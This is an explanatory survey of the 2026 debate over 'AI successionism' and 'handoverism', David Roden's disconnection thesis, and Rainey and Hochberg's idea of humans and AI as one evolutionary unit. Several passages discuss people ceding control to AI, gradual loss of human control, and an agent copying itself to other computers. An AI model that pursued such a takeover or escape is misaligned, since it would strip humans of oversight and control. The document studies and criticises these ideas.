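Kulveit's theory predicts that belief in succession should be most common among people close to AI development. Reports from San Francisco fit this prediction, but they could also be explained by insiders knowing more about what AI can do. One reader objected that the same analysis could explain belief in AI danger, and that Kulveit should have answered successionists' arguments before analysing their motives. Kulveit replied that he had somewhat similar concerns about the ideas surrounding AI doom and agreed that he should have used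 several examples. His account gives people a reason to examine a comforting belief more carefully, but it doesn't show that the belief is false.

Not every version of the idea comes from contempt for humanity. The American Scholar's *The End Is Only the Beginning* contrasts antihumanists, who think the world would lose little if humans vanished, with transhumanists, who hope their posthuman successors will preserve what is best in people. Moravec belongs with the transhumanists. In *The penalty of Adams*, Ćirković (2026) rejects the pairing of the two movements as a "false symmetry".

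### The debate of 2026

In 2026 the argument moved from specialists' essays into the general press. Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026) opens at a symposium that Faggella organised in New York the previous September. Brad Carson, a former member of Congress, told the audience that AI should be a tool for human flourishing. Faggella called him brave and said it was probably the only room in the country where most people disagreed with him.

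In October Elon Musk wrote that spreading superintelligence to the stars would be a great success for humanity, which he called a "biological bootloader", after the small program that starts a larger one. He did not say in the post what should happen to humanity afterwards. According to Torres (2026), in *Would the Singularity Foment War?*, many readers took the post as support for replacing people, and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus called it terrifying.

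The philosopher Émile Torres (2026) argues in *"AI Successionism" Is Dangerously Misleading* that the usual label for such views hides a larger group. Many influential people in Silicon Valley, Torres says, reject replacement by separate machines but still want posthumans to supplant our species, provided that these posthumans are transformed versions of themselves. Both plans are bad for someone who wants *Homo sapiens* to continue, but they differ greatly for someone who cares mainly about whether people alive now can take part.

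By November critics were using another word, "handoverism", for the belief that humanity should hand control to AI. Parekh (2026), in *'Handoverism'. Who Wants to Hand AI the Keys?*, describes how it spread after an essay by the writer Ruxandra Teslo and a post by the investor Bill Gurley. Someone can hold this belief and still reject Shiller's conclusion, since people could hand over control and survive. Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, quotes an employee of a large AI company who expects a benevolent AI to rule humanity permanently. He did not call this his preferred outcome, but he thought it much better than everyone dying. His reasoning depends on superintelligence being unstoppable, which Sutton's first three steps are also meant to establish.

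The number of people who hold such views is uncertain. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, reports Teslo's estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of people working on AI safety support a handover. Amodei, who runs Anthropic, had denied a week earlier that he or the company supported one. Williams argues that it is reasonable to infer support from Amodei's writing and from more explicit statements by other Anthropic leaders. Such inferences are difficult because people can sound alike whether they predict that AI will gain control, prefer that to a worse outcome, or want it to happen.

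Control could also pass to machines without anyone supporting the idea. Marshall (2026), in *The AI Debate About Human Sovereignty*, warns that key decisions across society may soon move from people to machines. If each company and government department delegates a little more because its rivals do, people could lose control through a series of choices that each seemed sensible. Sutton's wish for voluntary change does not cover this case well, because people would have consented only to individual steps, not to the result.

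### Kurzweil's merger and Vinge's warning

Moravec also proposed that humans join their successors by transferring their minds from brains to computers, where they could think a thousand times faster and exchange memories with others. He admitted in *After Life* that it would be disappointing to spend a long life listening to superintelligent machines describe their discoveries in baby talk. He doubted that improving the human body would be enough, because a genetically engineered superhuman, built from protein and slow neurons, would be "just a second-rate kind of robot". Kurzweil's enhanced humans start from biology but could end up much like Moravec's transferred minds. The two men differ mainly over people who never make the change. Kurzweil wants humanity to continue by merging with machines, whereas Moravec thought humanity's future would be secure even if only the machines survived.

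Vinge's expectations were closer to Moravec's. He cited *Mind Children* for the hardware trend on which he based his own dates, and Tyler notes that he too discussed Cairns-Smith in connection with a modern takeover. But their attitudes were very different. The Social Science Research Council's listing for *Mind Children* describes the book as an invitation to imagine a wonderful "postbiological" future, not a warning about robots. Vinge thought that humanity could go extinct and that the best outcome would be for humans to become their own successors, whereas Moravec and Sutton think a future without humans could also be a success.

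## David Roden's disconnection thesis: when a successor stops being human

Moravec and Sutton call intelligent machines humanity's descendants, but neither gives a test for when a descendant has stopped being human. David Roden, a philosopher who has taught at the Open University in Britain, proposes one. In his account, a being becomes posthuman when technical change allows it to function and reproduce outside the network of people and technology it came from. He calls this a disconnection.

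### The posthuman impasse

Roden's problem comes from Vinge, who thought superhuman minds might be too different from us for our ideas of good and evil to apply to them. In *The Disconnection Thesis*, Roden (2013) argues that anyone who might help create such minds has a duty to consider how their work could turn out, since some posthuman worlds might be wonderful and in others everyone might die. But they may be unable to judge beings so unlike themselves, and if they consider only the effects on humans, they ignore what could be the most important result. Roden calls this dilemma the "posthuman impasse".

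One of his examples is Charles Stross's novel *Accelerando*, in which an economy of software agents becomes too fast for conscious beings to take part in. It makes people redundant and breaks up inhabited planets for more productive uses. Readers know this is dreadful because Stross presents it that way, but people who met such an economy in reality would have no author to tell them whether anything in it had a life worth living.

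The impasse arises only if posthumans are possible. Roden uses the term "speculative posthumanism" for the claim that technical alteration could lead to descendants of present-day humans who are no longer human. This claim is weaker than predicting a Singularity because it says only what could happen and requires neither superhuman minds nor an intelligence explosion. Any technology that led to such descendants, quickly or slowly, would make it true.

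Roden's main evidence is that natural selection has already produced new forms of life, including us, and that nothing about the present seems to prevent more from appearing. This is a good reason to expect life to keep changing, but a weaker reason to expect technology to cause the change. His claim is plausible largely because he claims so little.

Speculative posthumanism differs from transhumanism, the view that people should use technology to improve themselves, though readers often confuse the two. John Danaher, writing for IEET, found Roden helpful in distinguishing them. Transhumanists usually want more of the qualities that humanists prize, such as reason and autonomy, whereas Roden's posthumans might lack them. In *Posthuman Life* (2014), the book that develops his theory, Roden complains that both sides of the enhancement debate imagine an upgraded or degraded version of us.

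He therefore writes of "alteration" instead of enhancement. Suppose people found a richer way to share thoughts and stopped using language. They might lose the ability to hold beliefs that a sentence can express, and gain an ability we have no word for. We could call this an improvement or a decline only if we had a scale that measured both abilities.

### The Wide Human and its descendants

In the narrow sense, a human is a member of the species *Homo sapiens*. Roden adds a wide sense, in which humanity is a network that also includes tools, languages, laws, cities and domestic animals. He calls this network the Wide Human. Something belongs to it as long as it depends on the network to keep itself functioning and contributes to the network in some way. People, mobile phones and toothbrushes all belong.

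Roden draws the boundary of the human widely enough to include a toothbrush, because people and technology have shaped each other. Early dairy farming favoured people who could digest milk as adults, which changed the genes of the farmers' descendants. Most people can divide large numbers only because they have learned long division and a system of written numerals. Cities and financial markets need people in turn, much as an animal needs its organs. If posthumans ever appear, he argues, this whole network will have produced them, so they may have no human parents.

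To cover such cases, he defines wide descent. Something is a wide human descendant if it results from a technically mediated process and has one of these causes:

- a part of the Wide Human (the starting clause)
- another wide human descendant (the recursive clause)

Suppose a company builds a robot, which builds a second robot, which builds a third. The company's robot is a wide human descendant under the starting clause, and the recursive clause covers the other two. It would also cover the thousandth robot in the series, even if no person had ever heard of it.

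Descent alone does not make any of these robots posthuman. According to the disconnection thesis, a wide human descendant is posthuman if and only if it meets at least one of two conditions:

1. It has ceased to belong to the Wide Human as a result of technical alteration.
2. It is a wide descendant of a being that ceased to belong in this way.

The condition about descent covers later generations, which never belonged to the network and so cannot leave it. Read literally, the condition oddly allows something to be posthuman and part of the Wide Human at the same time. This would happen if the descendants of independent robots moved to a human city and came to rely on it.

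Roden (2018), in *Disconnection at the Limit*, explains that only agents can disconnect. Otherwise a ruin or a discarded phone would become posthuman as soon as people had no use for it. His minimal agent is a system that maintains itself by using its surroundings. It does not have to reflect on its goals or follow social rules.

### Essences and Agar's test of interbreeding

A simpler approach would be to identify the essence of humanity, the properties every human must have. A descendant that lacked one of them would be posthuman. This would also help with the impasse, because if the capacity for moral choice were essential, we would know that some posthumans lacked it and could ask how bad that loss was.

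Roden objects that our best scientific explanations of how living things and societies arose do not use essences. Following the philosopher Manuel DeLanda, he treats a species as one large, scattered individual, which is close to Hull's view that a species is a lineage. The Wide Human is another such individual, so becoming posthuman is like a branch breaking off a tree. The disconnection thesis does not depend on this argument, because something could leave the network whether or not humans have an essence.

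Some critics say that posthumans are possible only if humans have an essence that posthumans would lack. Roden answers that two groups can differ significantly without differing in essence. Kasper Raus finds this answer convincing in his review of Roden's book *Posthuman Life* for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews.

The philosopher Nicholas Agar uses a biological test for who is human. Bronstein (2010), in *Book review*, reports that Agar's *Humanity's End* adds to the interbreeding test of the Biological Species Concept the condition that members of a species must normally want to reproduce with one another. Posthumans would appear when radical enhancement created a reproductive barrier between altered people and everyone else. Blackford (2021), in *Destiny and Desire*, gives Agar's examples of radical enhancement: abilities that dramatically exceed Albert Einstein's intellect, Usain Bolt's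 speed or Jeanne Calment's 122-year lifespan.

Roden thinks this test suits the evolutionary past better than the future. If genetic engineers routinely moved genes between species, the inability to interbreed would matter much less. Like the Biological Species Concept, the test cannot classify machines. Bronstein similarly suggests that the idea of a species may become obsolete if most reproduction takes place in a petri dish. Bronstein would instead define a species by "social reproduction", which is closer to Roden's network.

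Suppose engineers altered some people so that they could have fertile children only with one another, and changed nothing else. They would be a new species by the interbreeding test, though they might share offices, languages and friends with everyone else. They would still belong to the Wide Human in Roden's account, which seems the better answer.

### Applying the definition to four cases

| Case | Can it function and reproduce without the human network? | Posthuman? |
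|---|---|---|
| A woman with a pacemaker | No | No |
| A pet pig | Not while it depends on its owner | No |
| An AI agent in a data centre in 2026 | No | No |
| Machines that mine, build and repair everything they need | Yes | Yes |

A pacemaker makes its wearer more dependent on the network, because she needs doctors to check it and a surgeon to replace it when the battery runs down. The same is true of most implants Carvalko describes. His narrator Helen calls herself posthuman after she accepts a synthetic genome, but she doesn't meet Roden's definition because she still lives in a society of people, companies and governments.

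The pig is a harder case than it looks because escaped pigs can survive and breed in the wild. These pigs have left the network, but they are not posthuman because their ability to leave did not come from technical alteration. If engineers edited pigs' genes so that the animals could live where no pig had lived before, and some escaped there, they would seem to be posthuman under Roden's definition. In his 2018 paper, Roden writes of "powerful nonhuman agents", which may exclude pigs, but power is not one of his two conditions.

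Roden wrote in 2013 that AI systems had not disconnected, because people build and maintain them and human artefacts power them. This still applies to agents in 2026, even those that work unsupervised for days. *Unplugging a Seemingly Sentient Machine Is the Rational Choice* (2026) likewise classifies current AI systems as not self-maintaining. An agent that copied itself to other computers would be "feral" in Boudry and Friederich's sense but not in Roden's, since it would still need human-built chips and electricity.

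The definition of the Wide Human has a gap. Belonging requires both depending on the network and contributing to it. A program that ran on stolen computing time and did nothing useful would not contribute, so strictly it would not belong. But it could not function without the network, and Roden's remarks about AI suggest that he would count it as still connected.

The self-maintaining machines would have to be almost completely independent. If they made 99 per cent of their parts but imported their computer chips, they would still belong to the Wide Human, because they would fail as their old chips wore out if people stopped sending new ones. They would disconnect when they learned to make chips too, even if they kept buying cheaper ones from people.

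### Disconnection without superintelligence

None of these verdicts depends on how intelligent the being is, and great intelligence is not sufficient for disconnection. A superintelligence that relied on people for electricity and repairs would belong to the Wide Human, so Vinge's Singularity could happen without producing anything posthuman in Roden's sense. Kurzweil's enhanced people would also belong if they and their machines remained in one network with everyone else.

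A being does not need high intelligence to be posthuman. Machines that could only gather materials, repair themselves and copy themselves would be posthuman if they needed nothing from people, even if they were no cleverer than ants. Roden thinks beings less capable than humans are unlikely to disconnect, but he does not rule it out.

This clearly separates independence from intelligence, but independence may not be what matters most. A superintelligence that ran every government but depended on human electricians would change people's lives far more than simple machines copying themselves on an asteroid. Utopia or Dystopia's *The King of Weird Futures*, a review of *Posthuman Life*, raises a similar objection. Species isolated on an island can diverge quickly from their relatives, but technology now develops rapidly worldwide. The reviewer therefore expects the most disruptive changes to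 come from within the Wide Human, which has the resources to spread them.

The definition may also include too much. Suppose colonists on Mars had equipment that made them self-sufficient, and then lost contact with Earth. Technology would have taken them out of the old network, but they would still be ordinary people. Roden could answer that the technical alteration must change the beings themselves and not just their equipment. But he counts equipment as part of what makes us human in the wide sense, so he would find it difficult to separate the two.

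### Why nobody can predict a disconnection

Roden expects any disconnection to be "diachronically emergent", meaning that it results from a process over time and nobody can infer it from how the process began. People would have to let the process run to see the result. After seeing one disconnection, they might be able to predict later ones of the same kind.

He also argues that the only sure way to show a technology is feasible is to build a working example. Before that, nobody can know whether it could cause a disconnection, and afterwards a disconnection may already be close. As a parallel, he cites the work on formal languages by nineteenth-century thinkers such as George Boole and Gottlob Frege. Modern programming languages are built on this work, but no forecaster of the time could have foreseen its effect on the world. Raus compares our situation to crossing a bridge and realising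 it only when we look back from the other side.

The example of Boole and Frege shows that the remote effects of research are hard to foresee, but a disconnection might give more warning as it got closer. By Roden's definition, machines cannot disconnect while they need anything essential from people. Inspectors could list those needs, such as chips, electricity and repairs, and watch whether the list gets shorter. A shrinking list would not tell them what independent machines would be like, which is what Roden most wants to know, but it would give them a reason to look closely before the machines became independent.

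### An interest in making or becoming posthumans

Roden's way out of the impasse is to get into a position where judgement is possible. His argument has three steps:

1. We have an interest in judging the posthumans that our technology might produce.
2. We may be better able to judge them once a disconnection has happened.
3. We therefore have an interest in helping to create posthumans, or in becoming posthuman ourselves, where this would make them easier to understand.

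Roden took a bolder position in *Speculative Posthumanism and The Disconnection Thesis*, an early abstract of the essay. He preferred becoming posthuman to watching others do so, because those who changed might be able to shape the result. He concluded that the theory implies "an affirmative ethic of radical self-alteration".

An interest in finding something out does not always justify doing so. Doctors have an interest in knowing how a new virus would spread, but that does not justify releasing it. Our duty to judge posthumans also comes from our part in creating them, so if we created none, we would have none to judge. Roden can reply that nobody knows which research to avoid, but then nobody knows which research would produce posthumans either. His advice then amounts to continuing to develop technology while watching for signs of disconnection.

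Roden considers an objection based on the precautionary principle, which puts the burden of proof on people whose activities might cause serious harm. If disconnections are unpredictable, nobody can show in advance that one will be safe, so trying to cause one would be wrong. In *Humanity's End*, Agar similarly asks supporters of radical enhancement to show that they can avoid the dark outcomes he describes.

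Roden replies that the principle is either too strict or compatible with his proposal. If it forbids every technology whose distant effects are uncertain, it forbids almost everything, including giving up a technology people depend on. If it requires some evidence of harm before anyone acts, that evidence will not exist until a technology is close to causing a disconnection, so even cautious people would have to approach that point.

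This reply works against a ban on everything uncertain, but it does not rule out moderate precautions. A government could allow research on self-maintaining machines while requiring them to use a part that only people can make. In the early abstract, Roden argued that precaution makes sense only if we know the worst case, and that his theory rules out such knowledge. But in the later essay he accepts that a disconnection could lead to the rapid extinction of all humans, and we can know that this would be bad for us without understanding posthuman experience. Learning from disconnections also requires surviving them. If each one had a 10 per cent chance of killing everyone, humanity would have about a 35 per cent chance of surviving ten.

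The Utopia or Dystopia reviewer finds little guidance in *Posthuman Life* on how to regulate dangers that could end both human and posthuman life. He would also require that any posthumans we create suffer less than we do, but he fears they will instead come out of military or corporate competition.

### Whether humans could judge posthuman lives

Roden gives a reason this might be hard even for people who know a lot about posthumans. The philosopher Thomas Metzinger argues that our kind of selfhood depends on having senses and limbs that belong to a single body. A mind made of many separate mobile units might have experiences without feeling that they happen to anyone. Liberal moral theories value people's ability to form and pursue their own plans, but such a mind might be unable to see itself as having a life that could go well or badly.

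*Deconstruction and Excision in Philosophical Posthumanism* (Roden, 2010) described posthumans as possibly unintelligible in human terms. By 2013 Roden denied that they would be unintelligible in principle, because a fixed limit on human understanding would be part of a human essence. Any failure to understand them would be practical, he argued, and beings able to think in both human and posthuman ways might act as interpreters. But a practical limit can also be permanent. A dog will never understand calculus, whether or not dogs have an essence. Roden accepts that anyone who had not been similarly altered might be unable to understand posthuman thought.

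People face the same difficulty when they decide about their own lives. In *Becoming a Vampire*, the philosopher L. A. Paul imagines someone who has the chance to become a vampire. She cannot know what it is like until she is one, so she cannot compare it with her present life. Lyreskog and McKeown apply Paul's work to enhancement and conclude that a rational, informed choice may sometimes be impossible, particularly when the enhancement would change someone's thinking or morality.

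Blackford adds that radical enhancement would change the standards by which people later judge their decision. This is a serious problem for Roden's suggestion that we might become posthuman in order to judge posthumans, because the new posthumans' approval of the change might be a product of it rather than evidence that it was wise. Blackford thinks we probably have to choose by our present values, though these include some willingness to let our values change. He favours moving in small steps.

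Agar is willing to judge posthuman life by human values. In *Letter from Agar to Danaher on latest IEET articles*, he writes that we care about Jane Austen's fiction because of what it tells us about human beings. Radical enhancement would therefore make our future existence less valuable to us, even if our posthuman selves enjoyed it. This argument does not require knowing what posthuman life is like. It is a better reason to avoid becoming posthuman than to prevent posthumans from existing, since someone can be glad that bats exist without wanting to be one.

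Wolfendale (2018), in *The Reformatting of Homo Sapiens*, defends a "rationalist inhumanism" that keeps human reason but not its tie to our species. If all agents had to be able to give and respond to reasons, posthumans would be easier to judge, because we could at least ask them to justify what they did.

Roden thinks such a view of agency may be too narrow. He imagines a "hyperplastic" agent that can alter any detail of its own structure without losing the ability to do so again. If nobody can work out a mind's beliefs from physical facts about it, the agent could never tell what an alteration would make it believe or want. Concepts such as belief and desire would then be useless to it, and we could not understand it by asking for its reasons. Roden concedes that significant hyperplasticity may be impossible, but he uses the idea to warn that our concept of an agent may not apply to beings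 very unlike us.

### Reviews and Roden's later doubts

The imaginary agent is also a problem for Roden's own theory. If some agents are so strange that we could not recognise them as agents, we could not tell whether they had disconnected. In 2018 he concluded that the disconnection thesis "has no criteria for determining when disconnection occurs". This is a large concession, because the thesis had seemed to offer a test that did not require a theory of human nature. The problem matters less in ordinary cases, where engineers can check whether a machine needs people by tracing where its power and parts come from.

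Reviewers mostly admired *Posthuman Life*. Danaher called the project valuable, and the Utopia or Dystopia reviewer thought its greatest success was clarifying ideas. Raus also praised its clear concepts but warned that the discussions of Heidegger and Deleuze are highly technical.

Raus mainly objects that Roden says too little about the difference between an agent and a moral agent. Roden suggests that posthumans might be better than us at reflecting on their principles, but Raus replies that morality also involves motivation and emotion. Self-maintaining machines could meet every condition for disconnection without caring about anyone.

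## Paul Rainey and Michael Hochberg: humans and AI as one evolutionary unit

Roden's posthumans would leave the human network, but the evolutionary biologists Paul Rainey and Michael Hochberg consider a successor that would form inside it. This would happen if people and AI came to depend on each other so heavily that natural selection acted on them together. Rainey is a director of the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology in Plön, Germany, where his department studies how bacteria evolve cooperation and multicellular life. Hochberg works at the University of Montpellier.

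### Major transitions and new individuals

Their theory builds on *The Major Transitions in Evolution* (1995), in which John Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry described a few events that made life much more complex. Some, such as the origin of language, changed how living things store and pass on information. Others, which biologists call evolutionary transitions in individuality, joined formerly separate units into one individual.

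The distant ancestors of a liver cell were single-celled organisms that divided whenever they could. A liver cell can still divide, but its descendants die with the body, and only eggs and sperm pass genes to the next generation. Bodies vary, reproduce and resemble their parents, so they themselves meet Lewontin's three conditions. Some selection among cells continues, though. A cancer cell that ignores the signals to stop dividing outgrows its neighbours, even if this kills the body they all depend on.

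Biologists call a transition fraternal when the units that join are close relatives, like the cells that formed the first animals. They call a merger of unlike units egalitarian. One such merger, between two very different microbes, an archaeon and a bacterium, produced the complex cells that make up animals, plants and fungi. The bacterium's descendants are the mitochondria, which supply the cell with energy. Despite the name, the partners in an egalitarian transition may end up far from equal. Mitochondria, for example, have lost most of their genes.

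Rainey (2023), in *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI*, explains that each type of transition has its own difficulty. Related cells that stay together are already alike, but it is hard for them to reproduce as a group. When the partners are of different kinds, each can already reproduce separately, and the difficulty is reproducing together so that their offspring inherit the partnership. A union of humans and AI would be of this second, egalitarian type.

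### Ecological scaffolding

Any theory of these transitions has a chicken-and-egg problem. Natural selection can act on groups only if groups vary, reproduce and pass on their traits, so selection among groups cannot explain how groups first came to do these things. Rainey's answer is that the surroundings can do them on the group's behalf. He calls this ecological scaffolding, and illustrates it with bacteria in a pond:

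1. The bacteria use up the oxygen in the water. They can get more at the surface, but only if they have something to hold on to. A single cell settles on each reed and multiplies into a floating mat.
2. The reeds stand far enough apart to keep the mats separate, so the mats differ from one another.
3. A mat eventually grows too heavy and sinks. A cell from another mat then drifts over and settles on the empty reed.
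4. The new mat grows from that one cell, so it resembles the mat the cell came from.

The mats now meet Lewontin's conditions, although no cell has evolved the ability to form a group. Fast-growing cells may do well for a while, but their mats sink sooner and colonise fewer reeds. Cells that grow slowly and produce more glue can outcompete them in the long run. If the cells later evolve ways of keeping the group together and reproducing it without the reeds, the mats no longer need the scaffold.

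### The experiment with red and green bacteria

Rainey's 2023 article includes an experiment that Dave Rogers and Ellen McConnell ran with two strains of the bacterium *Pseudomonas fluorescens*. The strains were identical except that one glowed red and the other green. An even mixture looked yellow.

Rogers and McConnell put an even mixture into 60 small wells of nutrient. Every 48 hours they chose 30 of the 60 communities and discarded the rest. They took two samples of about 100 cells from each chosen community and put each sample into a fresh well. In one arm of the experiment they chose the 30 communities whose colour was closest to an even mixture, and in the other they chose 30 at random. Both arms ran for 35 cycles, or 70 days.

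Green cells grew slightly faster than red ones. In the random arm, green cells took over every community. In the arm selected for colour, the communities stayed yellow, so selection among communities had overcome the green cells' advantage. The differences that selection acted on arose partly because small samples vary by chance. If a community is exactly half red, nearly three in four samples of 100 cells will contain between 45 and 55 red ones, and the rest will be further from even.

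The experiment shows that an outside rule can make selection act on groups whose members have no tendency to cooperate. The experimenters enforced that rule throughout, so the experiment does not show a transition in individuality. The two strains were also the same bacterium in different colours, so they are a poor model for partners as different as a person and a program.

Rainey expects that longer selection would favour cells that interact. If only one in ten offspring communities closely resembled its parent, and a mutant red cell that interacts with green cells raised that to one in two, communities with the mutant would soon replace the others. *Eco-evolutionary dynamics of nested Darwinian populations and the emergence of community-level heredity* (Doulcier, Lambert and colleagues, 2020) develops the theory behind this prediction. In its models, communities evolve interactions that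 correct the colour ratio, and they keep doing so after the scaffold has gone.

That outcome is not guaranteed. Doulcier, Takacs and colleagues (2024), in *Stability of ecologically scaffolded traits during evolutionary transitions in individuality*, modelled cells that live in patches of food and either divide or leave for another patch. When each cell had a fixed chance of leaving, the scaffold changed that chance, but the change reversed once the old conditions returned. The new behaviour could last only if cells responded to how many neighbours they had. Even then, group life had to be stable under the old conditions once it existed, and the scaffold had to last long enough for the population to get there. Researchers have also tested scaffolding mostly on units of the same kind. *Individuality Through Ecology* names the 2020 study as the exception.

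### Copying devices from parents to children

Rainey considers whether humans could become parts of something like a beehive, and thinks it very unlikely. Rulers would have to assign people to groups, forbid them to have children outside the group, and split successful groups in two. Individuals would gain by breaking the rules, so the rulers could never stop enforcing them. He thinks a partnership with AI would be much easier to bring about, in six steps:

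1. People vary, have children and resemble their parents.
2. Each person carries a device with software that learns from its user, so the devices come to differ too.
3. The devices affect how long people live and how many children they have, for example through health advice or the choice of a partner.
4. When a child receives a device, someone copies onto it what a parent's device has learned.
5. Pairs of people and devices now vary, reproduce and pass on their traits, so natural selection acts on the pairs.
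6. Selection favours pairs that work well together. People and devices become more dependent on each other, until the partnership no longer needs any outside rule to hold it together.

The scaffold could be a law requiring everyone to carry a device and pass on its contents to their children. Rainey points out that many parents already give children their old phones with the apps still installed. He suspects that copying from one parent would work best, by analogy with mitochondria, which normally come from the mother alone. Two competing sets in one cell could harm the offspring. Unlike Kurzweil's merger, the proposal needs no brain implants, though Rainey expects selection to eventually favour closer physical contact between people and their devices.

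Rainey argues that AI differs from a tool such as a hammer because it can respond to each person and change what that person does next, while a hammer can hardly learn from its user. This is his answer to the objection that people have also evolved alongside hammers without becoming one organism with them. The difference also matters for inheritance, because an AI assistant could pass on the adjustments it made over a person's lifetime, whereas a hammer passes on almost nothing of its owner's life.

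### A numerical example

Suppose there are two kinds of assistant, A and B, and children get theirs from their mothers. Of every 100 mothers, 20 use A and raise 2.5 children each on average, while 80 use B and raise 2. The mothers with A have 50 children and those with B have 160, so if every child's assistant is a copy of the mother's, 50 of the 210 children, or 24 per cent, have A.

The table also shows what happens if only half the children receive a copy. The other half get an assistant at random, with the same chance of A as in their mothers' generation.

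| Generation | Every child gets a copy | Half get a copy | None get a copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 1 | 24% | 22% | 20% |
| 2 | 28% | 24% | 20% |
| 3 | 33% | 26% | 20% |
| 4 | 38% | 28% | 20% |
| 5 | 43% | 31% | 20% |

Five generations take about 125 years. The example assumes that A causes the extra children and keeps its advantage throughout, that the copies are exact, and that nobody switches assistants. These assumptions are all generous, and there is no evidence that any software has such an effect on family size.

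Assistant A spreads only because its users have more children, whether or not they are happier or better informed. An assistant that nudged people into marrying early would spread more than one that made them content and childless.

The example also doesn't amount to a new individual. If A has the same effect on everyone, one could say that assistants are evolving and people are their environment. The pair matters as a unit only if success depends on how well a particular person and assistant suit each other and children inherit the match. Sexual reproduction partly breaks up the match, since a child would get all of her mother's assistant but only half of her mother's genes. This doesn't necessarily rule out the proposal, because mitochondria are inherited in the same way and are still part of the cell.

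### The 2025 article and its global AI

In September 2025 Rainey and Hochberg published an opinion article in PNAS that considered a single AI system spread across the world instead of personal devices. *Could humans and AI become a new evolutionary individual?* (Bownds, 2025) reproduces the article's opening, which describes an AI "diffuse in structure, nonreplicating, yet unified in function". Economic competition might produce such a system without anyone planning it. It would advise people and learn from them, and would probably rewrite its own code in response. Humans would provide bodies, energy and reproduction, while the AI coordinated their memory and decisions.

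The Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *Between Cooperation and Convergence* (2025) lists three early signs of humans and AI becoming one evolutionary unit. AI already influences people's choice of partner, careers and access to education. People train AI systems, which then shape people's behaviour. People who rely on AI for memory and decisions find it harder to manage without it. These signs show influence and dependence, but not inheritance. According to heise online's *Are humans and AI merging to form an "evolutionary individual"?*, Rainey and Hochberg themselves call the thesis speculative.

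A single global AI fits the theory less well than personal devices do. Selection requires a population, and if all of humanity belonged to one human-AI compound, it would have no rivals to outbreed. Bownds reads the article as describing competition between cultures, each combined with its own AI. Those cultures would be rivals, but selection would also require them to produce offspring.

Rainey (2026), in *Autogenic transitions in individuality*, largely accepts this point. "Autogenic" refers to the fact that AI comes from within the human lineage, whereas the ancestor of mitochondria was a separate organism. He distinguishes three routes:

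| Route | Does the AI reproduce? | Does the compound reproduce? |
|---|---|---|
| Lasting AI infrastructure, as in the 2025 article | No | No |
| AI systems that copy themselves and form partnerships with people | Yes | It could |
| AI passed from parents to children, as in the 2023 article | Only when people copy it | Yes |

Rainey concludes that lasting infrastructure stays "largely outside the domain of full Darwinian individuality". It could still act as a scaffold, for example if institutions made having children depend on using a particular AI.

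His best biological evidence that something can arise inside a lineage and then evolve separately comes from contagious cancers. The cells of a facial tumour in Tasmanian devils, for instance, spread from one animal to another and have outlived the devil they came from. But these tumours are parasites, so they are stronger evidence that something can escape its lineage than that it can become a partner. The Max Planck Society's *When does a tool become part of an individual?* (2026) stresses that Rainey's paper "does not predict that this will happen". Others have reached the idea by studying the range of possible minds. *Cognition spaces* (2026) suggests that human–AI pairs could become "a novel selective unit" over long periods.

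### Shi's five levels of integration

An evolutionary individual does not necessarily have a single mind. Shi (2026), in *From evolutionary individuality to cognitive integration*, accepts Rainey and Hochberg's question and also asks when a person and an AI would form a single mind. He distinguishes five levels.

| Level | How to recognise it | Status in 2026, according to Shi |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Instrumental use | Taking the AI away leaves the person's habits of thought unchanged | Current tools |
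| 2. Cognitive scaffolding | The AI organises or retrieves information, but the person sets the goals and judges the results | Common |
| 3. Recurrent functional coupling | Over many sessions, each partner's next step regularly depends on the other's | Emerging |
| 4. Partial informational integration | Shared records make future behaviour depend on a joint history, and each partner corrects some of the other's errors | Possible with AI agents |
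| 5. Constitutive cognitive integration | Person and AI jointly maintain and revise memories that guide many kinds of thought and serve the person's goals | Not established |

(Shi's "scaffolding" means support for thinking and has nothing to do with reeds or group reproduction.)

Dependence alone does not put anyone at the top level. A driver who is lost without her navigation system depends on it completely, but the map never becomes part of how she remembers her life. For Shi to place someone at that level, what the person recalls would have to alter the AI's record, and what the AI retrieves would have to alter how the person later remembers and reasons.

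These levels are independent of Rainey's criterion. A woman could share a mind with an AI at level 5, but if someone deleted the AI when she died, her children would inherit nothing of the partnership. A simple health app at level 1 could be subject to selection if families copied its settings faithfully for centuries. The growing use of AI in daily life is therefore evidence about Shi's question, but only weak evidence about whether a transition in individuality has begun.

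### The dispute over human societies

Some researchers think people are already becoming parts of a larger individual, society itself, with or without AI. Carmel (2023), in *Human societal development*, tests this on the largest societies of the past 12,000 years. He uses three measures that also rose when cells formed animals and when insects formed colonies:

- **Size.** The largest society grew from hundreds of people to more than a billion.
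- **Specialisation.** Hunter-gatherers had two to four occupations. The first Mesopotamian cities had more than ten and the Roman Empire several hundred, and a current American list has 5,412.
- **Inseparability.** A few members of a hunter-gatherer band could leave and found a new one. Since the first cities, hardly any small group has had all the skills it would need to survive in isolation.

In early animals and insect colonies, the first division of labour was between members that reproduced and members that did not. Carmel notes that human societies differ greatly in this respect, since none has developed such a division, even with a billion people. He argues that a cultural transition does not require it, because societies can change when their members change their behaviour, without anyone dying out. He also predicts, among other things, that courts will increasingly side with the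 state in disputes with individuals.

Nejad Kourki (2025), in *Major transitions in sociocultural evolution*, thinks the lack of reproduction is decisive. Following the biologist Daniel McShea, he distinguishes three ways to succeed under selection: lasting, growing and reproducing. Only reproduction builds the complex adaptations found in true individuals, and societies mostly succeed by lasting or growing. An empire that conquers its neighbours, for example, grows without producing offspring. Rainey agrees with the sceptics about societies, and compares one society replacing another to grey squirrels replacing red ones in parts of Britain.

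The sceptics have the better argument on whether societies are individuals in the sense that animals are. Carmel's measures show that people have become more dependent on one another, which could happen without any new unit of selection. Carmel, Shavit and colleagues (2023) call the field "still largely speculative" in *Human socio-cultural evolution in light of evolutionary transitions*, their introduction to a collection in which they deliberately put McShea's sceptical paper last.

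The objection about reproduction is weaker against Rainey's pairs, because people do have children. But another of McShea's objections also applies to them. Unlike a cell, which belongs to one body, a person belongs to a family, a firm and a nation whose memberships overlap. Similarly, someone may use one company's AI at work, another's at home and a third's in the car, and it is unclear which of these AIs would be the other half of the pair.

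### Slow generations and fast software

The simplest difficulty for the 2023 proposal is that human generations are about 25 years apart, while developers replace their software constantly. In an essay for the magazine *Max Planck Research*, Rainey (2023) answers that it doesn't matter how often the device and its operating system change, as long as children receive what the algorithms have learned.

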